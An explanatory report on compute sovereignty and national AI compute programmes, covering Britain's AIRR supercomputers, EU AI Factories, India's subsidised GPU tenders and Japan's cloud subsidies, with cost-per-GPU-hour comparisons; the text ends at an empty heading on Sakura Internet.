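# Compute sovereignty and national AI compute programmes in the 2020s

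## What compute sovereignty means and why governments want it

Compute sovereignty is a country's control over "compute", the computing power and hardware on which its AI depends. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, note that almost all western democracies have adopted policies since 2022 to gain more autonomy over compute, including industrial policies meant to bring parts of the supply chain within their borders. Some governments have bought supercomputers, while others pay private companies to install AI chips in the country.

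"Sovereign AI" is the wider aim of national control over AI. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) adopts a scheme by Singh and Sengupta that divides it into four pillars: data, compute, models, and the norms that govern them. A country may have much more control over one pillar than over the others. Compute has the largest physical footprint of the four, in buildings, electricity and water.

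### Renting and owning a machine

Suppose a ministry wants a language model to draft replies to letters from the public. It needs accelerators, which are chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games, and the American company Nvidia is the largest supplier. Someone must first train the model by fitting it to a very large body of text. The ministry can then run the finished model to draft each reply, which is called inference.

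The usual unit for both is the GPU-hour, one accelerator used for one hour. A ministry that runs eight accelerators continuously uses about 70,000 GPU-hours a year. Training a leading model takes far more. Lehdonvirta (2023), in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, estimated that training ChatGPT would take a single GPU of the kind found in a high-end home computer about 288 years, or some 2.5 million GPU-hours. Eight such GPUs would need 36 years, and ten thousand would need about eleven days if the work divided perfectly between them. That estimate was for an early model, and Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which the compute behind frontier models doubled roughly every six months. A country can therefore do much of what it needs with modest machines if it only wants to run models, but it needs thousands of connected accelerators to train a leading one.

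The ministry can rent its eight accelerators from a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. It picks a "cloud region", a cluster of connected data centres near a named city, and sends the letters there. As the operator, the hyperscaler runs the machines, sets the price and can close the account. The ministry pays only for the hours it uses.

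Or the ministry can buy a server, put it in its own basement and have its own staff run it. No cloud company can then cut it off, but the ministry has to pay for the server even when it is idle, as well as for repairs and, in a few years, a replacement. It also still depends on foreign suppliers. The chips probably came from Nvidia, and they need Nvidia's CUDA software to work, as Davies and Vipra (2025) point out in *Computing Commons*, a study of public compute for the Ada Lovelace Institute.

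### Three levels of control

Whether the ministry's compute is "sovereign" therefore depends on which part of the arrangement one looks at. Hawkins and colleagues propose three levels:

1. how much AI compute stands on the country's territory;
2. the nationality of the companies that own the data centres;
3. the nationality of the vendors whose accelerators are inside.

A Polish ministry that rents computing power from an American hyperscaler's data centre in Warsaw has only the first level of compute sovereignty, which is compute located on national territory. Moving to a Polish cloud company would add the second level, a domestic provider. The ministry would still lack the third, domestic chips, as long as that company buys from Nvidia.

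Territory matters because a state can enforce its laws far more easily on a building within its borders than on one abroad, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). *The geography of AI compute*, from the OECD, adds that local compute shortens delays for nearby users and brings jobs and investment. Ownership matters because a company's home government can give it orders wherever its servers are. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) read such promises as an implicit admission that the exposure to American law remains. The chip vendor's nationality matters most when a country wants to buy or replace hardware. According to the same brief, Kazakhstan waited a long time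 for its first supercomputer because American export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes abroad, covered the Nvidia chips it needed.

To find out who has sovereignty at each level, Hawkins and colleagues surveyed nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. "Public" here means open to any paying customer, not state-owned. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* lists the nine: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. Together they had 225 cloud regions, and 132 of these, in 33 countries, offered accelerators. Twenty-four of the countries had hardware good enough to train models, and the other nine had only hardware suited to inference. Brazil was the only South American country with accelerators in these regions, and South Africa was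 the only African one.

The figures for ownership, which The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives, look quite unlike those for territory.

| | Cloud regions with accelerators on its territory | Cloud regions with accelerators run by its companies, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| Europe (EU territory; European companies) | 27 | 6 |
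| Rest of the world | 57 | not covered |

The EU is level with the United States in the number of cloud regions on its territory, with 27. But European companies run only six regions worldwide, so American or Chinese companies must run at least 21 of those in the EU. American companies run at least 61 regions outside the United States. Most of the accelerators were Nvidia's, although American and Chinese cloud companies have been investing in their own designs.

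Hawkins and colleagues conclude that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify as sovereign when judged by ownership. This is partly because the nine companies in the census are all American, Chinese or European, so no Indian or Japanese company could have appeared as an owner. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningfully to their home markets. The census also leaves out government supercomputers and companies' private clusters.

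A second weakness is that the census counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen accelerators weighs as much as one with tens of thousands. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, which used a smaller census of six providers taken in October 2023, found 27 regions with GPUs in China and 22 in the United States. Yet of the nine regions worldwide that offered Nvidia's H100, then the best chip, eight were in the United States and none was in China. Estimates of capacity show a more unequal distribution than counts of regions do. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, put the American share of global AI compute at 75 percent in 2026 and the Chinese share at 15 percent. The larger census is therefore good evidence of where customers can find AI compute and who owns it, but a poor measure of how much there is.

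### How "sovereign AI" became a term of policy

Talk of sovereignty over computers is older than the AI boom. DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024) traces one early version to a 2010 Chinese white paper that placed the internet within China under the state's jurisdiction. Chinese officials came to speak of "cyber sovereignty", stressing control of information, while the EU and its members preferred "digital sovereignty".

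The term "sovereign AI" spread largely because of a vendor, Nvidia. In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". He made similar remarks at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, published on Nvidia's blog on 28 February, defined it as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own "infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". Most of the post describes customers' projects. The French cloud company Scaleway was installing 1,016 of Nvidia's H100s, Italy's Fastweb was building a supercomputer for an Italian language model, and there were projects in India, Japan and Singapore. Under this definition, a country's infrastructure counts as its own even if every accelerator in it is Nvidia's. The definition therefore leaves out the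 third of the three levels that Hawkins and colleagues distinguish, which is where Nvidia's own position is strongest.

Nvidia had commercial reasons to promote the idea. In its May 2024 earnings report, it described sovereign AI as a business worth several billion dollars. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $30 billion, or 14 percent of the company's revenue, and by June 2026 they had found Nvidia leading or supporting "AI factories" in 25 countries. Nvidia uses the term for a complete AI data centre sold as a package, often to a national telephone company. The hyperscalers are designing chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Meinhardt and colleagues see Nvidia's deals with states and telephone companies as part of a strategy to depend less on the hyperscalers.

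Governments wanted compute before Huang's speeches. The policies that Hawkins and colleagues describe began in 2022, and *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) traces the interest to the American trade war with China in 2018. Nvidia supplied a name and a product to go with it, and governments took up the language. South Korea announced funding for "sovereign AI" based on Korean-language data, and in November 2025 President Macron of France asked for "sovereignty criteria" in the choice of sites for the EU's largest planned AI data centres. Yew and colleagues call the result "sovereignty as a service". They object that the customers give up part of the control they believe they are buying, since the company that supplies the chips also sells cloud services, models and training for local engineers.

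### Four motives and the compute they call for

CSET sorts governments' reasons into national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power. For deciding what to build, it is more useful to split national interest into security and economic growth, because they require different machines. The four motives are then security, economic growth, culture and autonomy.

A defence ministry that wants a model to read intercepted messages cannot send them to a foreign company's servers. It needs accelerators on home territory, cut off from outside networks and run by vetted staff, though it may not need many, since most of the work is inference. Davies and Vipra count military and strategic communications among the uses that large, general-purpose public machines serve well.

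Economic growth requires almost the opposite. Start-ups want plenty of GPU-hours on recent chips, soon and at a low price, and care little about the owner's nationality. A government that makes its start-ups wait for a domestic supplier may lose the growth it wanted. CSET makes a similar point about countries behind the technological frontier, for which adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

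Language and culture featured heavily in Nvidia's pitch. Huang said countries cannot afford to export their knowledge and culture for somebody else to "resell AI back to them", according to VentureBeat's *Why countries are in a race to build AI factories*. The need is real, because a model that has seen little text in a language tends to handle it badly. But meeting it takes a short period of training on good local data, after which the finished model is a file that can run on any suitable machine. Singapore has produced SEA-LION and MERaLiON, two families of open models for the languages of Southeast Asia, without making advanced AI chips of its own. Of the four motives, this one gives the weakest case for permanent national hardware. Yew and colleagues worry more about the data, and argue that Nvidia could use what passes through its services to improve its own multilingual models. They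 describe how this could happen but do not document a case.

Autonomy means being able to carry on when a foreign government or company withdraws its service. This worry was mostly hypothetical for years, until June 2026, when the American government forced Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to withdraw its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models came back on 1 July. QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* stresses that allies were not exempt. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), an Australian commentary, compares the withdrawal to the American sanctions that had halted parts of the International Criminal Court's work.

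It is less clear that national compute would have helped. A data centre in Canberra cannot run a Claude model unless Anthropic provides the model's parameters, which it does not publish. Domestic compute protects a country against the loss of a foreign cloud, but it helps against the loss of a foreign model only if the country has another model to run, either its own or an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone may download. The QUT commentary lists compute as one of four things that Australia needs, alongside control of data and of models. Full autonomy would also have to include chips, and hardly any country can achieve that. Brookings (2026) therefore recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, buys from several suppliers and makes sure it can move its work between them. Whether a given programme achieves this is open to dispute.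 Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) raises the possibility that British spending will buy only "managed dependence".

### Public ownership and subsidy

The main choice for a government that wants compute is whether to own the machines or pay others to provide them. Davies and Vipra, who interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts, also separate general-purpose public supercomputers from public machines designed for AI, and add a decentralised category in which public money links many smaller sites.

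Under public ownership, the state buys a supercomputer, usually houses it at a university or national laboratory, and allocates computing time to applicants. Britain and the EU have relied mainly on this method. It puts the compute on home territory and under a domestic operator, which covers the first two of the three levels. One drawback is that the projects are large and slow, so officials must choose the hardware long before anyone can use it. Another is that a machine meant for every kind of science may suit AI poorly.

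Under subsidy, the main method in India and Japan, private companies own the accelerators and the state pays part of the cost. It can give the money to the companies when they build, or to users as vouchers or discounts on each GPU-hour. The state then doesn't have to run a supercomputer, and users can go to companies that already know how to serve customers. How much sovereignty the state gains depends on the conditions attached to the subsidy. A subsidy open only to domestic companies with data centres in the country can reach the same two levels as a public supercomputer, whereas a voucher valid with any cloud company may be spent with a hyperscaler. Davies and Vipra warn that such schemes can end up simply subsidising incumbents, and judge that market-based provision cannot on its own contribute to digital or AI sovereignty.

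## Publicly owned supercomputers in Britain and the European Union

Britain provides public AI compute through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a pool of university supercomputers that researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free. It launched in July 2025 with two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with a conventional processor. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the government's guide for applicants, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

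Cambridge has since gained a third machine, Zenith, built with hardware from AMD, another American chip company. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) put £16 million into AMD hardware there in January 2026. In its press release, *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance among plans* (2026), DSIT promised that this money and a grant from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, would raise capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring. Zenith replaced Dawn on UKRI's application page in October. The government's current description, *AI Research Resource*, lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith.

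### From a grant to a working machine

The state pays for Isambard-AI, but the University of Bristol bought it and runs it. According to the university's *Isambard AI Project Description*, the grant lasts from October 2023 to December 2029 and allows for five years of operation. It covers hardware, software, installation, site preparation, electricity, security and staff. Britain therefore lacks only one of the three levels of control, domestic chips.

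The grant called for a test system of 168 accelerators by March 2024 and the main machine by the end of September 2024. AIRR formally launched 21 months after the grant and about ten months after the main machine was due, although some users had early access in the first half of 2025. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that London Economics, the consultancy that evaluated AIRR for the government, nevertheless called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" compared with other public infrastructure, which usually takes many years.

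The national supercomputer for general science, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, is being replaced much more slowly. The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) found that DSIT and UKRI had waited too long to replace the ageing machine and until recently had no overall strategy for computing. In March the auditors expected a 13-month gap between the closure of ARCHER2 and the start of its successor. UKRI believes it can limit the harm to researchers, but Mark Parsons, who directs EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that hosts both machines, calls the timing of the closure inexplicable (EPCC, 2026).

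### Two supercomputers at £750 million each

ARCHER2's successor in Edinburgh has a budget of up to £750 million. The AI supercomputer for AIRR that the prime minister announced in June 2026, also at £750 million, is a separate project. UKRI will own the Edinburgh machine, according to EPCC's *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), and scientists will use it for simulations of weather or aircraft engines as well as for AI. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), an invitation to potential hosts of the AIRR machine, describes the two as complementary investments.

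| | Edinburgh national supercomputer | New AIRR supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Site announced | June 2025 | DSIT still seeking a host in July 2026 |
| What the £750 million covers | Construction, contingency and five years' operation | Chips, other hardware and data centre; running costs may be extra |
| Electrical power | 24 megawatts for the machine | 20 to 30 megawatts when complete |
| Planned start | Early 2028 | Early 2028 for the first phase, 2029–30 for the rest |

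The equal prices are misleading because the Edinburgh budget has to cover five years of electricity and staff, while the AIRR budget may not have to. DSIT plans to spend £400 million of the AIRR budget on specialised chips, mostly for inference. It hopes to buy some of these from British companies under its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The other £350 million has to cover both conventional accelerators and the data centre. DSIT will keep control of the access rules, whoever hosts the machine.

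The new machine is part of a plan to make AIRR twenty times larger. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets a target of 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030, up from 21 in 2025, for a little over £1 billion. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build. Even if it had supplied all of the original 21 exaflops, another 399 at the same price would cost about £4.3 billion, so the target depends on the price of an AI exaflop falling by roughly three-quarters. Newer chips should provide much of that fall, partly by using fewer digits in each calculation. Using fewer digits raises the number of exaflops but doesn't speed up every user's work to the same degree.

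The Edinburgh machine's planned speed of about one exaflop is for the high-precision arithmetic that climate and engineering models need, so it cannot be compared with AIRR's much higher figure.

### Who gets the GPU-hours

Most newcomers to AIRR apply through the Gateway route, which UKRI describes in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The route is open to researchers in universities, companies and other British organisations. An applicant can ask for up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, enough to keep four or five chips running continuously. A member of staff lightly reviews the application and places it in one of three tiers. Every fortnight UKRI allocates free capacity, starting with the top tier. If there are too many good applications, it chooses partly at random, and it gives priority to people who have never used AIRR.

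Small and medium-sized companies can ask for twice as much through a second route, Rapid Access, if they are developing a product that is not yet on the market. A third route, Innovator, offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, but it closed to applications in January 2026. Its largest award would have been equivalent to running about 34 chips continuously for that period. These amounts are useful for testing a method or adapting an existing model, but far too small for training a leading one.

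Companies receive the compute free but, unlike universities, must pay a minimum share of their project's total costs. Subsidy rules limit the value of the compute to 45 percent of those costs for a small company doing experimental development, and to 25 percent for a large one. If an award of 10,000 GPU-hours were worth £15,700, the small company would have to spend about £19,200 of its own on software, staff and other costs. For earlier-stage research, the limit is 70 percent, so the small company would have to spend about £6,700.

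The Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million state venture capital fund, can give each company it backs up to a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is a hundred times the Gateway limit. If every chip in Isambard-AI ran all year without a fault, the machine would supply 48 million GPU-hours, enough for 48 awards of that size.

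The fund has had many more applicants than that. In *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), Sovereign AI reported over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. It responded by doubling the compute set aside for its companies. The requests show that start-ups want more compute than Isambard-AI can give them, but not how much they would buy. The average request was for about 335,000 GPU-hours, and applicants who pay nothing have little reason to ask for less. The companies might also use the hours over a longer period than the three months in which they applied.

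London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity during the period it studied, but that signs of a shortage appeared as the Sovereign AI awards began. Isambard-AI is not growing, so UKRI cannot offer universities the hours promised to favoured start-ups. In its roadmap, DSIT also guarantees compute to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Public ownership lets ministers set these priorities, but each one reduces the capacity left for the others.

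Governments can also rent computing capacity. DSIT (2025) told suppliers that it intended to buy cloud capacity to supplement AIRR's supercomputers, and in July 2026 it still described this service as forthcoming.

### What it costs to own a chip

TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* puts the cost of building Isambard-AI at £225 million and the cost of running it for five years at another £75 million, all paid by the government. The building cost alone is about £41,000 for each of the 5,448 chips, or £1.18 per GPU-hour over five years if the chips are in use 80 percent of the time. Including running costs raises the hourly figure to £1.57.

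The result depends heavily on how busy the machine is.

| Share of available hours in use | Full cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | £1.26 |
| 80 percent | £1.57 |
| 60 percent | £2.10 |
| 40 percent | £3.14 |

In 2025 specialist cloud companies commonly advertised Nvidia's H100, a GPU of the same generation as Isambard-AI's, at $2 to $3 an hour, or roughly £1.50 to £2.25. Hyperscalers tended to charge more. Isambard-AI therefore costs about as much as the cheapest of these offers when it is busy, and nearly as much as the most expensive at 60 percent use. The comparison slightly understates Isambard-AI's value, since thousands of closely connected chips are worth more to someone training a large model than the same number rented in small groups. But it also leaves out the cost of borrowing £225 million before the machine opened.

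It also assumes that the chips stay useful for the full five years. Isambard-AI was 11th and Dawn 92nd in the November 2025 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. A year later they were 15th and 117th. Dawn had by then left AIRR's application route, 15 months after the formal launch. If researchers stopped wanting Isambard-AI after four years, the cost at 80 percent use would rise from £1.57 to about £1.87 per GPU-hour. A tenant can move to newer chips when a contract ends, but Bristol must find users for its GH200s until the end of 2029.

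On price alone, owning a supercomputer is reasonable only if there is a steady queue of users for it, as there is in Britain.

### Estimates of the return

In November 2026 the government published two assessments of its AI compute, which Salmon summarises. The first, the London Economics evaluation, covers AIRR's creation and early operation, and draws partly on a survey of users. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of respondents thought the benefits were worth the time it took to get access, and about two-fifths of users said that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. These results are encouraging, but the respondents had received free compute and were judging their own work, and some would presumably have found compute elsewhere.

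The companion report on economic returns gives a central estimate of £6 in benefits for every £1 of British public investment in AI compute. Most of that return must be a forecast, since AIRR had been fully open for little more than a year. The estimate also depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the public machines. If half of the benefits would have arisen anyway, the return drops to £3. The spending would still break even if only a sixth of the benefits were both real and additional.

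London Economics had earlier estimated a similarly high return, £8.30 per £1 over five years, in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026). But the National Audit Office found such ratios of little use for choosing between research facilities, because the monetary value of what an individual project will deliver is so hard to estimate. The estimated return of £6 supports public spending on compute, but it does not show that owning was better than renting. Most of the benefits would also have followed if the government had given the same researchers vouchers for the same number of GPU-hours.

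A third study, by the consultancy Technopolis, surveyed users about where they get their compute. Almost half relied on local or private clusters, and companies made heavy use of commercial clouds. National facilities supplied just under a third of the compute academics used. That share is probably an overestimate, because Technopolis's recruitment favoured people who already used national machines.

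### EuroHPC, AI Factories and gigafactories

Parsons expects the Edinburgh machine to resemble the large GPU-based systems of EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers. For EuroHPC's largest systems, the EU pays up to half of the purchase and running costs, and the host country, sometimes with partner countries, pays the rest. Each side receives machine time in proportion to its contribution. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share to applicants from across the participating states, and the host allocates its own.

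JUPITER, which opened at Jülich in Germany in September 2025, had a budget of €500 million for purchase and six years of operation. EuroHPC provided half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia provided a quarter each. JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200 chips, the same type used in Isambard-AI. Its budget comes to about €21,000 (£18,000) per chip, compared with £55,000 for Isambard-AI, also including running costs. The two budgets may treat buildings differently, but a threefold difference is hard to explain by accounting alone. JUPITER's buyers probably got a much better price because their joint order was several times larger.

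In 2024 the EU amended EuroHPC's founding regulation to add AI Factories, which are supercomputing sites that also offer AI users training, data and technical help. EuroHPC selected seven bids in December 2024, six in March 2025 and six more that October, making 19. Some sites could begin at once with supercomputers they already had, such as LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, while others had to buy one first. Academic researchers can use the EU's share of computing time for free, and so can start-ups and small companies for research and innovation. Companies pay for ordinary commercial work.

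In February 2025, the European Commission proposed a much larger investment, a €20 billion fund to help finance several gigafactories with about 100,000 accelerators each. The EU amended the EuroHPC regulation again in early 2026 to allow this. Private investors are to pay most of the cost and can sell the compute, so gigafactories, unlike Isambard-AI, need paying customers.

Critics doubt that Europe has enough customers for the gigafactories. At 80 percent use, one gigafactory would have to sell about 700 million GPU-hours a year. Even at Isambard-AI's cost of £1.57 per GPU-hour, its customers would pay £1.1 billion a year. British start-ups requested 67 million GPU-hours of free computing time, enough to keep one gigafactory at 80 percent use for about five weeks.

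The Commission answered by pointing to the 76 expressions of interest it had received by June 2025, which proposed 60 sites in 16 member states and, it said, far exceeded its expectations. But these came from consortia that hoped to build gigafactories with public support, so they are evidence of willing suppliers and only indirectly of demand. A better argument for the Commission is that investors would lose the most if the machines went unused, which protects taxpayers as long as governments do not also promise to buy the unsold computing time.

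## Subsidised private capacity in India and Japan

India and Japan both subsidise AI chips that private companies own. India pays part of the bill when an approved user rents a GPU, while Japan pays part of the price when a company buys one.

### India's tender and the lowest bid

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹103.7 billion, then about $1.25 billion. *Union Government to Launch IndiaAI Compute Portal to Propel AI Development*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, puts the share for compute at ₹45.6 billion, or 44 percent. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set a target of 10,000 GPUs. It holds tenders to decide which companies can rent out GPUs under the scheme and at what price.

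MeitY's press release *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) describes the first round. Nineteen companies submitted proposals after August 2024. Thirteen met the basic criteria and presented their plans to a technical committee, which passed ten. Officials opened those ten companies' price bids in January 2025.

Companies bid separately for each type of chip. The lowest bidder joins the panel of approved suppliers first, and the others may supply that chip only if they match its price. E2E Networks bid ₹170 an hour for the H100 SXM, the version of Nvidia's H100 built for large servers, so other companies had to match ₹170 to supply it. The panel lasts 36 months, with an optional extra year, and MeitY holds further rounds to add chips and lower prices.

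In the second round a newcomer, Cyfuture, bid ₹153 for the H100 SXM, exactly 10 percent below E2E. It won several other categories by the same margin, according to the price tables in Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The method works less well where few companies compete. In the first round the lowest bid for a set of eight H100s in the PCIe version was ₹9,966 an hour, almost five times the price of renting eight separately. A different company bid ₹2,008 for the set in the second round.

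The companies had offered 18,693 GPUs in the first round, and later rounds brought the total to 38,231 by March 2026, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs* (2026). Most of the first batch were Nvidia H100s. The panel also offers chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. Its roughly 15 suppliers include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Netmagic, which is owned by Japan's NTT. The largest is Yotta Data Services, which was supplying nearly 17,000 of the panel's 34,333 GPUs, or about half, in July 2025, according to Mint's *Govt spending on AI makes India a draw for cloud firms*.

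### What a start-up pays

To use the scheme, a start-up needs official recognition, experience in AI and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding, according to IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?*. Researchers can qualify through their publications or citations. Each applicant then submits a project proposal and a draft bill based on the tender prices.

IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission, automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours. A committee reviews larger ones. Applications close on the 25th of each month and the committee publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next, so an applicant waits roughly two to six weeks. Approval lapses if the user doesn't start within 30 days. The state pays up to 40 percent of the bill, and the user pays the supplier the rest.

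A start-up that wants eight H100s for 25 days to adapt an open-weight model to Marathi needs 4,800 GPU-hours, which is just within the limit for automatic approval.

| Price basis | Per GPU-hour | Total bill |
|---|---|---|
| "Market price" in MeitY's first-round table | ₹480 | ₹2,304,000 |
| Specialist cloud company at $2.50, mid-2025 exchange rate | about ₹215 | about ₹1,032,000 |
| Lowest bid in the second round | ₹153 | ₹734,400 |
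| Start-up's share after a 40 percent subsidy | ₹91.80 | ₹440,640 |

The start-up pays nearly ₹600,000 less than it would at the specialist cloud company's prices, with about half the saving from the tender and half from the subsidy. Storage adds little to the cost, since the lowest bid for fast storage was ₹1.20 per gigabyte a month, or ₹12,000 a month for ten terabytes.

The official discounts look larger because of the prices MeitY compares the bids with. A ministerial reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, gave an average discount of 42 percent from market prices. But MeitY's table has a market price of ₹480 for one H100 SXM and ₹11,208 for eight, which is ₹1,401 each. A discount measured against the eight-GPU price is a poor guide to what a start-up would otherwise have paid.

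The government's usual figure of ₹65 per GPU-hour is an average over all the chips, including small ones suited only to inference. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) gives the subsidised price of an H100 as ₹92, which agrees with the calculation above. Nvidia's newer B200 would cost about ₹194 on the same terms.

### Sarvam and the idle GPUs

Most of the subsidy has gone to companies building Indian models. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, puts their share at over 85 percent of more than ₹11 billion. The best known of these companies is Sarvam AI, which the government chose in April 2025 to build a large open model for public services. Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

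Sarvam's reported award was 4,096 H100s for six months, billed at ₹2.47 billion. The website veda.ng, which traces the figures to the Economic Times, gives the subsidy as ₹987 million, or 40 percent. The government would receive debentures convertible into a 1 to 2 percent stake in the company. However, Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes a person familiar with the scheme who said that model builders get all their compute free. Both accounts could be right if another part of the mission's budget covers the remaining 60 percent. The parliamentary record does not include the terms given in the press reports.

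Smaller users have taken up much less. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole pool could supply that in about ten days. Sarvam's award alone is about 18 million GPU-hours, so the official total must exclude at least some model builders.

Counts of GPUs also show a lot of idle capacity. In the Economic Times figures that veda.ng repeats, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22 percent of those committed. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported in March that only a fifth were in use. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use, about 40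 percent of the pool. That is close to the share assigned in the Economic Times figures, so the count may include GPUs that were assigned but not running.

telecomlive blames slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Takshashila Institution argues that the approval process costs developers time, and proposes vouchers that they could spend at once with any cloud company meeting open standards. Such vouchers would be quicker, though some of the money would go to AWS or Azure. A consultant whom Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, interviewed complained of a seven-day cap on leases, which makes it risky to adapt a model over a longer period. He also said that more than 60 percent of the start-ups asking for access wanted GPUs for inference. A chatbot has to keep running for as long as it has customers, so its owner needs a price and a supply that will last well beyond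 the first project.

### India's changes in 2026

Suppliers also complained about receiving nothing for unused hours on GPUs they had committed at very low prices. In the fourth round, nine companies passed the technical stage, but bidders warned that rising costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. Yotta nevertheless offered 17,000 Nvidia B300 GPUs.

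The Indian government agreed to let suppliers sell their capacity at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world, according to officials cited in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" and that foreign sales would keep the companies profitable until demand grew.

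The second change puts much more public money at risk. The government will buy five years of time on the new round's 10,000 GPUs from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. If the purchase covers every hour, it amounts to 438 million GPU-hours. An official illustrated the scheme with earlier bids of ₹57 an hour for an Intel chip and ₹168 for an AMD one. At ₹57 the commitment would cost ₹25 billion, and at ₹168 it would cost ₹74 billion, well over the mission's entire compute budget. Longer contracts should lower prices, and users may repay part of the cost, but only for the hours they use.

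The government cut the IndiaAI mission's allocation for 2025–26 from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion and set ₹10 billion for the following year. By February 2026 IndiaAI had received only ₹4 billion in cash since the mission began, according to veda.ng. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists ₹13.3 billion of compute subsidy as allocated, so much of that subsidy must still have been unpaid. Low use kept spending down under the original scheme, but it does not do so under a five-year purchase.

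MeitY has also ordered a supercomputer of about 1.1 exaflops for a government data centre in Delhi, which adds a small amount of publicly owned capacity.

### Japan's cloud subsidies

Japan's support for AI compute grew out of a law on supply chains. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the cabinet designate goods that the population or economy cannot do without and whose supply from abroad might fail. The first list, in December 2022, had 11 categories, mostly physical goods such as semiconductors, batteries, fertilisers and antibiotics, but it also included "cloud programs", the software behind cloud services. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) worried that Japan relied on a few American companies for a service that most other industries now needed.

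In Japan, a company that wants support submits a plan for securing the supply of a designated good. If the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry approves the plan, it can pay part of the investment, and for AI compute it has paid up to half. The company owns the machines, finds its own customers and sets its own prices. Unlike a supplier in India, it doesn't have to match a rival's bid for each type of chip.

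METI announced the main awards in 2023 and 2024.

| Company | Maximum subsidy, 2023 | Maximum subsidy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | ¥6.8 billion | ¥50.1 billion |
| SoftBank | ¥5.3 billion | ¥42.1 billion |
| KDDI | – | ¥10.2 billion |
| Highreso | – | ¥7.7 billion |
| Rutilea | – | ¥2.5 billion |
| GMO Internet | – | ¥1.9 billion |

These awards total about ¥127 billion, or about $800 million at mid-2024 exchange rates. SoftBank and KDDI are two of Japan's largest telephone companies. Sakura Internet, which received 45 percent of the money, is a much smaller web-hosting company with a data centre at Ishikari in Hokkaido.

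METI's GENIAC programme, which began in February 2024, also pays part of the computing costs of Japanese companies and universities that develop models. However, the hardware subsidies came with no guarantee that the new capacity would have customers.

### Sakura Internet's gamble

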